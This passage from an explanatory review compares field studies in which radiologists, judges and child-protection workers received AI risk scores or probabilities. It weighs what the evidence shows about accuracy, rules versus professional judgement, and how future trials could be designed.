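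Another reason for caution is that about 60% of the extra cancers detected (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists first read each scan without seeing the AI's results. Any scan that the AI scored above a fixed cut-off then went to a joint discussion, even if no radiologist had flagged it. According to figures that Eisemann and colleagues cite, one radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls. The AI's score was therefore useful even though it couldn't influence the first reading. Because the study used a single cut-off, it didn't test whether finer grades would have added anything.

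### Risk scores that judges can ignore

Judges in many American courts receive graded risk scores for people under arrest and are free to decide how to use them. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and eight facts about criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, the risk that a person will miss a court date and the risk of a new arrest. It also flags people at risk of violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation, such as releasing the person or requiring cash bail. The judge sees both the scores and the recommendation.

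Researchers tested the assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, by giving it to the judge in a randomly chosen half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without the assessment and 76% with it, but the error rate didn't change. An error means requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or releasing someone who wouldn't have. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on decisions.

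The recommendations may have been too poor to help. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following them would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. If that estimate is correct, the judge was right to disregard many of them.

Showing judges the assessment had more effect on decisions in a larger trial in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. The judges were much stricter than the recommendations. They released about 18% of people without bail when they didn't see the assessment and 24% when they did. Where it recommended release, their decisions matched it in 20% of cases when they didn't see it and 28% when they did.

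Whether these were better decisions depends on how much harm unnecessary bail does compared with a new crime. Imai and colleagues calculated the results for a range of values. The more harm they assumed unnecessary bail does, the more often the decisions made with the assessment were better. As with the two builders, a decision can't be judged right or wrong until someone states how much harm each mistake does. *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes from the wider research that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

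Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does nothing, but a judge needs to know how much bail would change the outcome. Suppose one person has a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail and a 38% chance with bail, while for another the chances are 30% and 10%. The first person has the higher risk score, but bail lowers the chance of a new arrest by only 2 percentage points for that person, compared with 20 for the second. This corresponds to the difference in the cost-loss rule between the whole loss and the part that protection prevents. Even a perfectly calibrated risk score can therefore fail to rank cases by how much action would help. Imai and colleagues propose scores that take account of the outcome under each possible decision, though they haven't built one for use in court.

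### Three responses to similar child-protection scores

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive far more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. Some agencies give their staff a score based on the family's history. Three recent studies examined how staff used these scores.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether teams of social workers in a Colorado county could see a risk score. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a similar trial with supervisors in Northampton County. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used a software glitch in a large western county that let screening teams display the score in morning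 sessions but not in the afternoon.

| Study | Sample | Did action follow the score? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | 4,681 children | No, the investigation rate hardly varied with it | 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury |
| Baron and colleagues | 4,752 referrals | Yes, with more services and foster care at the highest scores | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | About 130,000 observations | Yes, with fewer investigations at low scores | Small effects that faded over time |

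The Colorado result is the most surprising, because children benefited even though teams didn't scale their investigations to the score. Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, but they seem to have chosen better which ones to investigate when they had it. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% otherwise. With the score, children the teams didn't investigate also came to slightly less harm, though that difference is less certain.

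Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising the family's history, leaving the team more time to consider the new report. Notes from the meetings partly support this. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family's situation. The benefit was also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

There were good reasons not to follow the score closely. It didn't account for the new allegation, so a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would receive a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. Many children with high scores already had an open case, so another visit might have achieved little. As with bail, a high risk didn't necessarily mean that acting would help much.

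The teams also treated the score as a ranking. The screen showed the predicted chance of removal, which was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20, but the teams seem to have discussed only the scores. Someone who assumed that risk rose in proportion to the score would have greatly underestimated the difference in risk between a child who scored 15 and one who scored 20.

The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the score's accuracy. When teams tried to look up the score but found it temporarily unavailable, children's outcomes resembled those in the comparison group, which suggests that the score mattered. But seeing any score, high or low, might have improved the discussion by reminding teams to consider the family's history. Grimon and Mills also chose which children to include in their main hospital analysis after registering their plan, although the results were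 similar when all the children were included.

In Northampton County, supervisors concentrated action on the highest scores, and later reports of maltreatment fell. But such reports are an imperfect measure of harm. In Colorado, reports didn't clearly change even though injuries fell, and a child in foster care may meet different people who could make a report. The two trials therefore don't show whether following the score closely is better.

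In the study of morning and afternoon sessions, the effect was strongest in the first months, then weakened as staff returned to their routines. The study wasn't randomised, and one of its authors, Rhema Vaithianathan, led the development of the Colorado tool. But if the effect really did fade, a trial that ends after a few months could overstate a score's effect over several years.

### Radiologists who saw only probabilities

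Agarwal and colleagues tested 227 working radiologists, who on average gained nothing from an AI's probabilities. The cases came from past patients, so the radiologists' answers affected nobody's treatment. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each answer with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The average combines two opposite effects. The radiologists' assessments improved when the AI's predictions were highly confident and got worse when they were uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading and harmed those who were confident. An uncertain prediction would not harm someone who used the probabilities correctly, because she could leave her own estimate unchanged. These radiologists instead moved towards the AI's figure as if it were independent evidence.

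PRAIM's software avoided this problem by showing radiologists nothing when the AI was uncertain. That may be one reason AI assistance appeared to work better there, though the two studies also differed in the disease, the AI and the way radiologists worked. If professionals misuse uncertain probabilities, designers could show only the confident ones. But a user with good independent evidence would then lose a figure she could have combined with that evidence.

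### Fixed rules or professional judgement?

Fixed rules did better than judgement in these studies, but the comparison is unfair because the two were used in different kinds of work. The rules were used in breast screening, where the AI examined the same scans as the radiologists and graded the same thing they were looking for. Judges and social workers received scores based on past records, and these scores left out facts about the case in front of them. Judgement might also have done well in screening, and a fixed rule might have done badly in court or social work.

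Estimates of what a rule would have achieved differ in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most of their cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output, and few to a radiologist with AI help. Grimon and Mills, by contrast, estimate that child protection social workers with the score did better than they would have under a rule requiring them to investigate every child above a certain score. In Wisconsin, too, the judge did better than the recommendations alone would have done. Nobody applied these rules, so the estimates depend on assumptions about cases in which the professional and the AI disagreed.

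The pattern fits the earlier point about shared and independent evidence. A rule suits cases where the person knows little that the AI doesn't, because discretion then mostly adds mistakes. But a rule ignores any important evidence that only the person has. If a social worker learns from a neighbour that a violent parent has just returned home, a score based on last year's records can't reflect that, and neither can a decision that follows the score by rule.

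A triage rule keeps working after the novelty wears off, whereas the score's influence on social workers faded. But someone may have to reset the rule's cut-offs whenever the AI changes. The maker of PRAIM's software updated the AI models three times during the study.

### Grade or recommendation?

None of these studies shows how much a grade adds to a plain recommendation. Screening in MASAI's AI group combined a triage rule with decision support. PRAIM's radiologists saw labels and alerts, and the alerts also showed them where to look. Judges received scores and a recommendation on the same page, so a judge who became more lenient might have been responding to either. The child-protection trials compared having a score with having none.

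Agarwal and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of graded outputs, because their radiologists saw probabilities without a recommendation. But the experiment compared these probabilities with no AI help, so it can't show whether the radiologists would have done better or worse with a simple "disease" or "no disease" label.

A trial could separate the effect of seeing a grade from the effect of the information in it. One group of professionals would get the AI's recommendation alone, and a second would get the recommendation with its grade. A third group, working only on past cases so that no patient is harmed, would see grades that the researchers had shuffled between cases. If the third group improved as much as the second, the information in the grades would not explain the benefit. The same method could test whether professionals do better when they follow a fixed cut-off or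 when they use their own judgment about the same grades.

If a grade reduced interval cancers by as much as MASAI's whole system appeared to, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, such a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than ten times as many as MASAI had. If researchers counted cancers found at screening instead, and the grade produced all of MASAI's increase from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, about 46,000 women in each group would be enough, but some of the cancers counted might never have harmed anyone.
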